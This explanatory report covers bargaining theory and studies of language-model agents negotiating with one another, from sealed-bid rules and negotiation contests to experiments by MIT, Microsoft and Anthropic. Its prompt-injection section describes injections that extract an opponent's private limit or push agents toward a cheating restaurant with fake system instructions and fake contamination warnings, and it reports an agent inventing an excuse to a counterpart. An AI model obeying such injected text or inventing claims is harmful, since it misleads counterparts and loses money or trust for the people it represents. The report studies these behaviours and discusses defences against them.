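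Adding up these steps from zero shows that a buyer with value b must expect a gain of at least b²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, sellers must also expect 1/6 on average. The two sides together need 1/3, but the trades create only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

The loss can shrink or disappear when the theorem's conditions don't hold. If the buyer's lowest possible value is above the seller's highest, any price in between secures every deal. A fixed price can also work when there are gaps within the ranges of possible values. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a price of 2 secures every worthwhile trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption that traders value money in proportion to its amount, and shows that efficient trade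 is possible if private information doesn't affect preferences too strongly. The loss also shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers in a market grows. And if the fleets owned a depot in equal shares and one was to buy the other out, suitable rules could always give it to the fleet that values it more.

The theorem does not determine how much is lost. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best voluntary, balanced mechanism always captures at least half of the possible gains, and that in some cases it can't capture more than half. The previous guarantee was about 32%. The paper is a recent preprint, but *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) already builds on its result.

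### How far to shade a bid

In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson analyse a simple rule in which the buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise they don't trade.

Suppose again that both values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. If a buyer raises its bid by 0.01, it wins a few extra trades, each worth roughly its value minus its bid. But it also pays 0.005 more in every trade that it would have made anyway. The best bid balances the two effects, and the seller faces the same choice in reverse. One equilibrium has a simple form:

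seller's price = 2/3 × seller's value + 1/4

buyer's price = 2/3 × buyer's value + 1/12

A buyer with a value of 0.8 bids about 0.62, and a seller with a value of 0.2 asks for about 0.38, so they trade at 0.5. The two sides trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, which means that only 9/16 of the worthwhile trades take place. The trades that fail have the least to gain, so the two sides still capture 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other voluntary, balanced rules do better in this case.

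In the depot example, suppose each side's value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 140. The gap then has to be at least 35 for a deal. With values of 100 and 60, the first fleet offers to pay 78.3 of the joint bill, the second asks it for 75, and they settle on 76.7. If the second fleet's costs had been 70 instead of 80, the depot would still have saved 30 a day, but the second fleet would have asked for 81.7, so there would have been no deal.

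The same rule has other equilibria. If the seller always asks for 1 and the buyer always bids 0, neither can do better by changing its own price, and they never trade. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria, whose results range from the best possible to no gains.

People seem to find the good equilibrium. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments in which subjects captured a large part of the gains and bid roughly in line with the formulas. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) found similar agreement with Chatterjee and Samuelson's solution over 50 rounds of bargaining. But programs from different makers might not settle on the same equilibrium, especially if they meet only once.

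### An arbiter that splits the difference

Cognizant, an IT services company, has applied almost the same rule to AI agents. Its paper *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (September 2026) describes a demonstration in which language-model agents can search for a holiday but can't set a binding price. The buyer's side creates a mandate with a private maximum price that it can't change later. On the seller's side, ordinary code submits a private minimum, so no language model chooses it.

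The arbiter is also ordinary code. If the ceiling is above the catalogue price, the arbiter lowers it to that price. It then checks that the floor is no higher than the ceiling and sets the price halfway between them. In Cognizant's example, the catalogue price is $1,050, the floor is $910 and the ceiling is $1,000, so the price is $955. With a ceiling of $900, there would be no deal. The consumer must approve an offer before any money moves.

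The halfway price is Nash's solution, as Cognizant points out, but only if the floor and ceiling are true. Principals have good reason to misstate them. Suppose the buyer's true ceiling is $1,000, and it thinks the seller will honestly state a floor that is equally likely to lie anywhere from $850 to $1,050. If the buyer enters $1,000, it expects to gain about $28. If it enters $950, it misses a deal whenever the floor is between $950 and $1,000, but it pays $25 less in every deal it still makes, and its expected gain rises to $37.50. In Cognizant's example, entering $950 would lower the price from $955 to $930.

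The seller can do the same. If both true limits are equally likely to lie anywhere from $850 to $1,050, then in the sealed-bid equilibrium the buyer enters $967 and the seller $940. The price is $953, almost the same as with honest figures. But if the buyer's true limit were $955, it would enter $937 and the arbiter would report no agreement, although any price from $910 to $955 would suit both. Deals fail this way whenever the buyer's true limit is above the seller's by less than $50.

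Cognizant bans the agents from filling in the binding numbers themselves, partly to keep them from making overly generous deals. This helps because nobody can talk a language model into a price that it has no power to set. But the principals still have an incentive to misstate the limits, and Cognizant acknowledges that it has no safeguard against this.

The price also reveals what the other side entered. A buyer who entered $1,000 and paid $955 can work out that the seller entered $910, and could enter $910 next time. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) presented a second demonstration in November, in which a consumer's agent books a room at a demonstration hotel. The arbiter restricts repeated negotiations over identical bookings so that a buyer can't find the hotel's lowest acceptable price by trial and error. But a buyer might get around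 this by moving the dates by a day or using a second agent. Both descriptions come from Cognizant, which calls the arbiter a "minimum viable implementation".

### Conceding by the clock

Most negotiating programs make offers over many rounds instead of submitting one sealed price. The theorem still applies, because it covers any protocol, but delay can reveal something about each side's value. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* constructs an equilibrium in which bargainers who expect larger gains settle sooner. A supplier can thus learn about a buyer's hidden demand from the buyer's behaviour. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) sets up this situation for language models.

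Calculating such an equilibrium is difficult even with one price and simple assumptions. Programmers therefore often use a rule that depends only on the time left. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings published the standard formula in 1998. In its simplest form it is

offer at time t = opening offer + (limit − opening offer) × (t / T)^(1/β),

where T is the deadline and β sets the shape of the curve. With β below 1, the agent barely moves until the deadline is near. Researchers call this strategy Boulware, after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive known for making one offer and refusing to change it. With β above 1, the agent makes most of its concessions early, and researchers call it a conceder.

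Suppose the first fleet's agent opens by offering to pay 50 of the joint bill, and its limit is 100.

| Time used | Stubborn (β = 0.2) | Steady (β = 1) | Yielding (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 25% | 50.0 | 62.5 | 87.9 |
| 50% | 51.6 | 75.0 | 93.5 |
| 75% | 61.9 | 87.5 | 97.2 |
| 90% | 79.5 | 95.0 | 99.0 |
| 100% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The second fleet's agent opens by asking the first to pay 110, but would accept as little as 60. If the first agent is stubborn and the second yielding, their offers meet at about 63, and the first fleet gets 37 of the 40 saved. If both are stubborn, the offers meet at 80, but only after 90% of the time has passed. A slow connection near the deadline could then prevent a deal.

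An agent that follows the formula exactly will offer its true limit at the deadline, so an opponent that recognises the curve can wait for it. The programmer can prevent this by entering a false limit of, say, 90. The agent then misses any deal that requires the first fleet to pay more than that, so the programmer faces the same trade-off as in the sealed-bid game.

Holding out also seems to work for language models. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15,000 negotiations between five models with hidden limits. One model won the largest share of the surplus and closed the most deals by making extreme opening offers and then conceding enough to reach agreement. Even the strongest models missed some deals that would have benefited both sides.

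### Reading the opponent and trading across issues

An agent that follows a time-based curve ignores what the other agent does. An agent with an opponent model tries to work out the other side's preferences from its offers. If price is the only issue, the agent can plot the other side's concessions and guess where they will stop. With several issues, it can also learn which ones matter most to the other side.

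The fleets can reach better deals when they value things differently. Suppose they have agreed to share the depot but must still allocate the early-morning bays and the vehicle wash. The bays are worth 20 a day to the first fleet and 5 to the second, and the wash is worth 5 to the first and 15 to the second. If they share both equally, the first gains 12.5 and the second 10. If the first takes the bays and the second takes the wash, the first gains 20 and the second 15.

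The agents can find this trade without stating their values. If the second fleet's agent asks for the wash in every offer but keeps changing its demand for the bays, the wash probably matters more to it. Many opponent models just count how often a demand appears and how often it changes. They turn these counts into weights and add up the weighted values to estimate what a whole deal is worth to the other side. This fits the usual test scenarios, in which true preferences are also weighted sums, as *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes for a 2022 contest.

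But an agent that knows its opponent is counting can mislead by pretending to want something it doesn't need, as Facebook's bargaining programs did.

### What the tournaments have shown

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition has tested such programs against each other every year since 2010. The latest edition ended in Bremen in August (ANAC, 2026). In its bilateral contests, each program knows its own preferences but not its opponent's, and the two take turns making offers until a deadline. According to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025), a program's preferences stay fixed throughout a negotiation. Fixed preferences make results easier to compare, but real principals sometimes change their minds.

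Simple strategies have done surprisingly well. *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024) notes that most entrants, including the winners, were rule-based. In 2025, two programs tied for first place in the main league, where an agent bargained with several opponents in turn. According to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, one searched a tree of possible later deals, and the other used a time-based concession curve and set its rate by reinforcement learning.

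In the supply-chain league, programs buy materials and sell products for simulated factories while bargaining with several partners at once. For the second year in a row, the winners relied on rules of thumb suited to that market instead of complex models of their opponents. Aydoğan and colleagues suggest that robustness and low costs matter more than such models in volatile markets like this one. The models may also have had too little evidence to learn from, since each negotiation is short. Progress also slowed, and the 2024 winner in one of the league's two tracks was still the top performer there in 2025.

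The organisers made deception part of the score for 2026. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) explains the idea with Anna and Bart, who are dividing a basket of fruit. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, and Bart the reverse. If both are honest, Anna might take the cherries and Bart the bananas, and they might split the apples. But if Anna pretends to love bananas, she can "give them up" and ask for all the apples as well as the cherries, while Bart thinks he has won the fruit they both wanted most.

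Each program's score had two parts. The first was its gain over no deal, as a fraction of the most it could have gained. The second was its share of one extra point, which the two programs split in proportion to how accurately each had estimated the other's ranking of the possible deals. If one program's estimate scored 0.8 for accuracy and the other's 0.4, the more accurate program got two thirds of the point. A program could therefore increase its share by estimating its opponent's preferences well, by hiding its own, or both.

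Test rounds during the season show how much a strategy's success depends on its opponents. In a March round listed in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)* (2026), the organisers' default program scored 5,155, ahead of a Boulware program (4,686) and one that conceded steadily (4,511). On the season's closing leaderboard, in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026), the default program came last with 1,245, while the best entrant scored 5,154. The scenarios had changed and the default program may have too, but the new opponents probably explain much of the fall.

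In a round in May, the Boulware program's average score was 5,075 and the steady one's was 4,839. ANAC's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026) also shows that each program scored zero in at least a quarter of its negotiations, presumably because those negotiations ended without a deal. A company that needs a depot by March might prefer a program with a lower average but fewer failures.

### Can secrecy make the limits honest?

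Secure computation, a branch of cryptography, lets two parties calculate a result from their private numbers without revealing them to each other or anyone else. Each party splits its number into random-looking pieces, and the programs calculate with the pieces. The fleets could apply the halfway rule this way, without an arbiter that sees both limits, and would learn only the price or that there was no deal.

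This keeps the limits that the companies enter private, but it doesn't make the companies enter their true limits. Myerson and Satterthwaite's coordinator already receives each report in confidence, so their theorem holds even when secrecy is perfect. The result can also reveal a limit. If the price is set halfway between the two limits entered, either fleet can use the price and its own limit to calculate the other's.

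Cryptography could also prove that the number a company entered matches its signed mandate, but the company could then put the false limit in the mandate. A proof helps more if it rests on facts that somebody else has checked, such as the rent on the second fleet's yard, because that leaves less information private. This works only for values that leave records, which excludes how much a family would pay for a trip to the seaside.

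A trusted intermediary can keep limits secret and subsidise the deal. It could charge the buyer the seller's stated value and pay the seller the buyer's stated value. Neither side's statement would affect its own price, so each would do best to state its true value, as in a second-price auction. But the first fleet would pay 60, the second would receive 100, and the intermediary would lose 40, the whole saving from the deal. If the two agents colluded, the seller could state 0 and the buyer 140, and together they would collect 140 from the intermediary.

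Few intermediaries would accept such losses, and one that seeks a profit makes the original problem worse. When values lie between 0 and 1, Myerson and Satterthwaite find that a broker earns the most by allowing a trade only if the buyer's value is at least 1/2 higher than the seller's. This rule eliminates half of the possible gains, and the broker keeps half of what remains. Cognizant expects arbiters to come from third-party companies that both sides trust, so it matters how those companies charge.

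A fixed price removes the incentive to lie and needs no subsidy. Each side can only accept or refuse, and can't change the price by misstating its value. Liu and colleagues cite a 1987 proof that fixed prices, or lotteries between them, are the only voluntary, balanced mechanisms in which honesty is best whatever the other side does. In the example with values from 0 to 1, a price of 0.5 captures 75% of the possible gains, compared with 84% under sealed bids. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that some fixed price loses no more than half of the possible gains if the seller's median value is below the buyer's. But somebody has to choose the price without knowing what the deal is worth to either side. If they set the first fleet's share of the depot bill at 110, the first fleet would refuse, and both fleets would lose the saving of 40 a day.

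## How well do language-model agents bargain with one another?

Language models misread offers and miscalculate, which bargaining theory assumes agents never do, so experiments are needed to measure how close their deals come to those the theory describes. Four studies have had language-model agents negotiate with each other in simulations. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition at MIT to which people from more than 40 countries submitted agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which customers' agents choose among businesses. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* and the experiments by Albayaydh and Zhao compare agents' deals with a calculated optimum.

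| Study | What the agents negotiated | Which agents | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Prices of used furniture, a rental contract, a job contract | 451 agents with prompts by 278 entrants | 180,098 negotiations |
| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | A supply contract with hidden demand | Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba | 9,840 negotiations |
| Albayaydh and Zhao | Two goods, an auction, a division of five jobs | Two small Llama models | 30 runs per condition, 24 for the jobs |
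| Bansal and colleagues | Orders from restaurants and building contractors | Nine models, from GPT-5 to small open ones | Up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, five runs each |

### Warm agents and dominant agents

The MIT entrants wrote only prompts, the standing instructions that tell a language model how to behave. They practised on the sale of a used lamp and got feedback from a round about a used table. In the final round, every agent met every other agent twice in each scenario. In the chair sale, whatever the buyer gained the seller lost. The rental and job contracts covered several issues, so the agents could create value by conceding on one issue in return for another, as the fleets could with the early-morning bays and the vehicle wash.

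GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers checked a sample of the ratings.

Warm agents reached deals significantly more often than cold ones. In the rental and job contracts, they earned fewer points per deal but more points overall. For example, a warm agent that closes nine deals in ten and gains 18 points from each would average 16.2 points per negotiation, while a cold one that closes seven in ten and gains 22 from each would average 15.4. Dominant agents got better terms when they closed a deal, but they were more likely to end without one. In the sale of the chair, dominant agents still earned more overall when failed talks were counted.

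The transcripts suggest how this happened. Warm agents asked more questions and thanked the other side more often. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and long conversations tended to end without a deal.

Vaccaro and colleagues compare this with Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the 1980s, in which "nice" programs did best at a repeated game of cooperation. The resemblance is loose, because Axelrod's nice programs never cheated first, while a warm agent may only be more polite.

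It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from warmth itself. Nobody assigned warmth at random, and entrants who wrote friendly prompts may have given better advice on other matters. The statistical model included only warmth and dominance, so it couldn't separate these influences. The 180,098 negotiations also came from just 451 agents, so the sample of prompts was much smaller than the number of negotiations suggests.

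Some entrants told their agents to reason in writing before they sent anything. This lets an agent work out its limit and guess which issues matter to the other side. Vaccaro and colleagues list such reasoning among the tactics that improved performance, but its effect is hard to isolate in a contest between whole prompts. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports a more controlled test that varied only how much reasoning GPT-5.2 did. With more reasoning, the model reached agreement sooner, but the total profit and its division did not change significantly. Extra preparation may therefore save time without improving the terms for a model that already reasons.

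### A supply contract with hidden demand

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a seller makes goods for 30 each and a buyer resells them for 60. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether its customers will want about 80 units or about 40, while the seller knows only that the two outcomes are equally likely. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds and can add messages in ordinary prose.

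A unit costs 30 to make and sells for 60, so it is worth making if the chance of selling it is at least 50%. The efficient order is therefore 80 units when demand is high, for a joint profit of about 2,160, and 40 units when demand is low, for about 960.

Theory predicts agreement within two rounds. If the buyer opens, its offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts. If the seller opens, it should offer a contract that only a high-demand buyer would take. A low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counter-offer, which the seller accepts in the second round. The predicted average across all the cases in the main experiment is 1.25 rounds.

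The agents took 2.98. Buyers opened sensibly, asking for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. Sellers opened at 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the efficient orders for high and low demand. An order of 60 would waste 17% of the possible profit with a high-demand buyer and 38% with a low-demand one.

Most of these problems disappeared in the later rounds. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of the negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible profit. Poor terms accounted for 2.9 of the missing 4.6 percentage points, failed talks for 1.1, and deals in which one side lost money for 0.6.

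The harm from delay depends on how fast a deal loses value. The researchers told the agents each side's patience, the share of a deal's value that remains after each further round. With a patience of 0.9, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of the same deal in the first, and with a patience of 0.4 it is worth only 16%. Delay destroyed 21% to 34% of the possible profit, depending on the patience settings. Poor terms and failed talks brought the total loss to between 25% and 39%.

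The size of those losses depends on the discount, which the researchers chose and describe as a stress test. A round between two programs takes seconds, so two extra rounds would make almost no difference to the fleets unless a manager had to approve each offer.

The researchers also tried two changes to the set-up, and neither helped. Agents that could exchange only numbers reached agreement slightly less often (96.4%), captured less of the profit (92.8%) and took 3.15 rounds. In a separate comparison, removing the discount from the instructions lengthened the talks from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, with no significant change in the profit captured. The researchers recommend limiting the number of rounds and setting procedures for final offers, but they did not test whether a limit tighter than ten rounds would help.

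### Who gets the profit

In theory, the more patient side should get most of the profit, but the agents followed this pattern only weakly. Buyers got 40% of the profit when theory predicted about 13%, and 71% when it predicted 91%.

The split of profit also varied with the company that made the model. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, buyers got an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The Qwen result could mean that Qwen models buy well or that they sell poorly. Matches between the companies' best models suggest that they sell poorly, since Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to its rivals' models. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller.

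A company can also misstate its patience in its agent's instructions. When a company's true patience was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers if the instructions stated it truthfully. As buyers, five of the nine earned more when the instructions understated the company's patience, perhaps because they settled sooner. Rubinstein's model would suggest the opposite. A company would have to test the language model it uses before relying on either result.

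### Missing a good trade

In Albayaydh and Zhao's main task, agents can miss a good trade by settling for one that looks fair. Two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One values a unit of A at 2 and a unit of B at 1, and the other has the opposite values. Their joint value is 400 if each takes all of the good it prefers, but only 300, or 75% of the maximum, if they split both goods equally.

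By that measure, both Llama models did hardly better in free text, where they averaged 75% to 76%, than if they had split everything in half. Even with typed messages, the larger model achieved only about a third of the possible improvement. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that training models to be agreeable may make them concede too early or accept the other side's view of what is fair, but they didn't test this.

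The researchers designed their message rules and checking program for two companies' agents connected over A2A, but their experiments ran two copies of the same model against each other, and they report no trial over a live A2A connection. They also didn't measure how much time or money the checking program would require. Adding the program to typed messages raised the smaller model's average from 75.8% to 78.2% but lowered the larger model's from 83.5% to 82.8%. The program can verify that an offer has the required form, but it can't determine whether a better trade was available.

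A second experiment was an auction. Three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, each submitted a sealed bid, and the winner was to pay the second-highest bid. The agent that valued the item most won every time with both models. It bid exactly 90 in all 30 runs with Llama 4 Scout, but only once with the smaller Llama 3.1, where the winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

Albayaydh and Zhao consider this their most important result, because the smaller model didn't bid truthfully even under a rule that makes truthful bidding the best strategy. But if the losers bid their true values, the smaller model's errors cost it nothing in this test, since any bid above 65 wins at the same price. Against a rival who valued the item at 95, a bid of 100 would have won at 95, a loss of 5.

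In the third task, three agents had to divide five jobs among themselves, with all three accepting exactly the same division within six rounds. They succeeded in only 1 of 24 attempts. The program also mistakenly imposed the same strict message format on the version meant to be free text, so the failures may have as much to do with the rules as with the model.

### Taking the first offer

Microsoft's simulation tests how an agent chooses whom to deal with, which the other studies leave out. A customer's agent might have to order a plate of flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searches a list, questions the restaurants' agents, receives proposals and pays for one.

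A purchase has value to the customer only if it meets every requirement, and that value is twice the average price of the items. If the flautas cost 11 on average, they are worth 22. A customer who pays 10 for them gains 12 if the restaurant is suitable but loses 10 if it has no outdoor seating.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the agents received the three best matches directly. All the models did worse when they had to write their own searches, but the leading models still did better than a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignores the amenities.

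When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it can probably do better than this. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but the extra enquiries didn't lead to better purchases.

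The models tended to choose whichever proposal arrived first. Every model chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time, and in some tests GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose another. The paper's summary puts the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, but it was smaller for GPT-4.1 with contractors, where the model chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. The order of the search results had little effect on the leading models, so the bias concerns the order of replies.

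The experiment suggests, but doesn't quite prove, that a business gains more from a faster server than from a lower price when customers' agents behave this way. Bansal and colleagues describe the three businesses in their test of search order as identical. If the businesses in the test of reply order were also identical, an agent lost nothing by accepting the first proposal, and the test doesn't show what it would do if a better one arrived ten seconds later. The losses from longer lists suggest that haste does harm customers, since an unsuitable business is more likely to reply first when the list is longer, but the researchers offer this only as a hypothesis.

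The market's rules could remove the bias without any change to the models. The Contract Net Protocol already sets a deadline for bids, and a market could hold every proposal until the deadline and deliver them together. The agent might then favour the proposal listed first, but the market could shuffle the order.

### Prompt injection as a bargaining tactic

An opponent can put a prompt injection in a bargaining message as easily as in an agent card. One entry in the MIT competition used prompt injection to extract private information from opposing agents. Vaccaro and colleagues list this among the effective tactics that theories of human negotiation can't explain.

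Theories of bargaining with hidden values assume that each side decides what to reveal. But when a language model's instructions state the worst deal it can accept, the only protection for that limit may be another instruction to keep it secret.

A prompt injection can also target an agent's choice of partner. Bansal and colleagues put two kinds in restaurants' descriptions. The simpler kind was a fake system instruction to always choose that restaurant. The stronger kind was a fake emergency warning that a named rival had closed because of contamination and that others were under investigation for fraud.

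GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent all their payments to the cheating business. The attacks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and little on GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted them, but under the stronger injection it sent the cheating restaurant an average of 1.6 out of a possible 3 payments. Invented awards and customer reviews also misled the two small models, and might deceive a person as well.

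These results probably overstate how safe the resistant models are, because the attacks were fixed texts. In a real negotiation, an attacker can reword the message until it works, and can practise beforehand on its own copy of the model.

A company can protect its limit better by never giving it to the model. Ordinary code could hold the number and tell the model only whether an offer is acceptable. The model could still leak which offers the code had refused, but it couldn't reveal the limit itself. Another defence is to let the agents exchange only numbers. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the share of possible profit captured fell by only 2.6 percentage points under this restriction. The loss would be larger for a contract with more than two terms, because the agents couldn't suggest anything new.

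### Do stronger models close the gap?

Stronger models make far fewer outright mistakes. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the companies' best models captured an average of 98.9% of the possible profit, their middle models 96.4% and their oldest 91.0%. Every agent had instructions to refuse deals that would lose money, but the oldest models still made such deals in 19.2% of negotiations and the middle ones in 0.6%. The best models made none when bargaining with copies of themselves and three in 1,440 matches between different companies' models, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

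Most of the loss-making deals came from the two models that don't reason before they answer, GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason, had a rate of 2.9%, although the study also put it in the lowest group. This is a reason to doubt that Albayaydh and Zhao's results with two small Llama models apply to newer systems. The best models in the supply-chain study came much closer to the efficient deal, though the task was different.

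Stronger models were no faster, with the best averaging 3.25 rounds and the oldest 2.75, apparently because the best kept looking for better terms. They also took a larger share of the profit. GPT-5.2 kept 65% when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini kept only 48% when it sold to GPT-5.2. This kind of upgrade benefits the company that pays for it, partly at the other side's expense. Among models from different developers, general ability was a poor predictor of profit share, as Qwen3-Max's weakness as a seller shows.

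Greater ability did not eliminate the agents' preference for the first proposal they received. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted manipulation best, was among the worst at waiting for a second offer.

People don't clearly bargain better than language models. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading games. People and language models achieved similar total gains, but the models made more cautious offers. The statistical agents gained the most by making aggressive proposals, though the other players often rejected them.

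Some of the findings may reflect the instructions more than the models. *Agentic markets* notes that agents' performance depends strongly on their prompts and on how developers implement them. The differences between OpenAI's, Google's and Alibaba's models were measured with one common set of prompts, and the researchers warn against treating them as fixed traits. They expect the exact shares to change with each new version. The broader pattern was the same in all three groups of models: agents found nearly all the value but took longer than they should in theory. The researchers only predict that this will hold for later models.

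The newest models in the four studies are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, all from the second half of 2025. MIT Sloan (2026) announced the journal publication of the competition in June 2026, but the negotiations took place more than a year earlier. The four studies therefore do not show how models from mid-2026 or later would bargain. The preference for the first proposal would be the easiest result to retest, because an experimenter would only need to make the second proposal cheaper and see whether the agent waits for it.

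## Do agents get good deals for the people they represent?

In most simulated negotiations, the researchers tell each agent what every outcome is worth to its principal. Real principals can seldom do this. The second fleet's manager may know that the vehicle wash matters to her drivers, but not that it is worth 15 a day. A real agent can therefore fail by misjudging what its principal wants, for example by selling a bicycle at an excellent price when the owner wanted to keep it. It can also judge correctly and still fail to get what its principal wants.

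### A market run by 69 agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each of them $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person's answers went into their agent's prompt. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in the company's chat system. They wrote in free text, without a negotiation protocol, and nobody could step in or approve a deal.

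The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods. Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But they were volunteers from a company that makes agents, and they were spending their employer's money. People spending their own money might be less keen.

Anthropic didn't measure how well the agents understood their principals, but some of the deals give an idea. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. As Anthropic noted, the guess at his taste was uncanny, but the purchase was poor because the agent hadn't worked out what he still needed. In another exchange, about a free day out with an employee's dog, an agent made up a claim that it had been busy moving into a new home. The outing still took place, but a company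 might rely on a similar invented detail when it signs a lease.

### What a stronger model was worth

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and the same goods, but only one counted. In two of the markets, including the one that counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. The participants didn't know about this difference until the end.

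| What Anthropic compared | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so the evidence is good for a difference in the number of deals and in both prices, but not in the chance of a sale or in satisfaction. The average item sold for $20.05, so the price differences were 12% to 13% of the average price.

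The price gap could be large. An Opus agent sold one seller's broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. For a lab-grown ruby, Opus opened at $60 and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65, while Haiku opened at $40 and came down to $35. Part of the stronger model's advantage may therefore come from its opening price rather than from how it haggles afterwards.

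The price estimates cover only items that sold, and the agents chose whom to deal with. Anthropic warns that its figures could overstate the model's effect if Opus agents simply found better opportunities. This hardly matters to the principal, since finding a keen buyer is part of the agent's job.

### Did anybody notice?

Participants also rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku agents. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

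The fairness ratings alone are weak evidence that the deals were fair. If 1 meant unfair to the seller and 7 meant unfair to the buyer, an agent that sold at high prices and bought at low ones would get ratings above 4 as a seller and below 4 as a buyer, which would average about 4.

The rankings are a better test. Participants saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and ranked the results. Of the 28 people who had an Opus agent in one mixed market and a Haiku agent in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. The result is therefore consistent both with people noticing no difference and with a mild preference for the better agent. Participants may also have cared more about which things they got than about a couple of dollars' difference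 in price.

Outside an experiment, a customer would find it even harder to spot a weak agent, because she would have only one result and nothing to compare it with.

### Telling an agent to be tough

Some participants wanted their agent to be nice to colleagues, while others asked it to negotiate hard and open with very low offers. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions received about $6 more per item. But they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and once Anthropic controlled for this, the effect of the instructions was no longer statistically significant. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell, and buyers who gave aggressive instructions didn't pay less.

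Instructions could still matter despite this result. The participants chose their own style, and a line about haggling is a small intervention compared with the full prompts that entrants wrote for the MIT competition, where warmth and dominance did affect the results. Anthropic itself cites research by Imas, Lee and Misra that found people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform. The agents in the office market did follow instructions about style. One participant asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent haggled in that voice over a bicycle, lowering the asking price from $75 to $65.

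### Five minutes of talk about books

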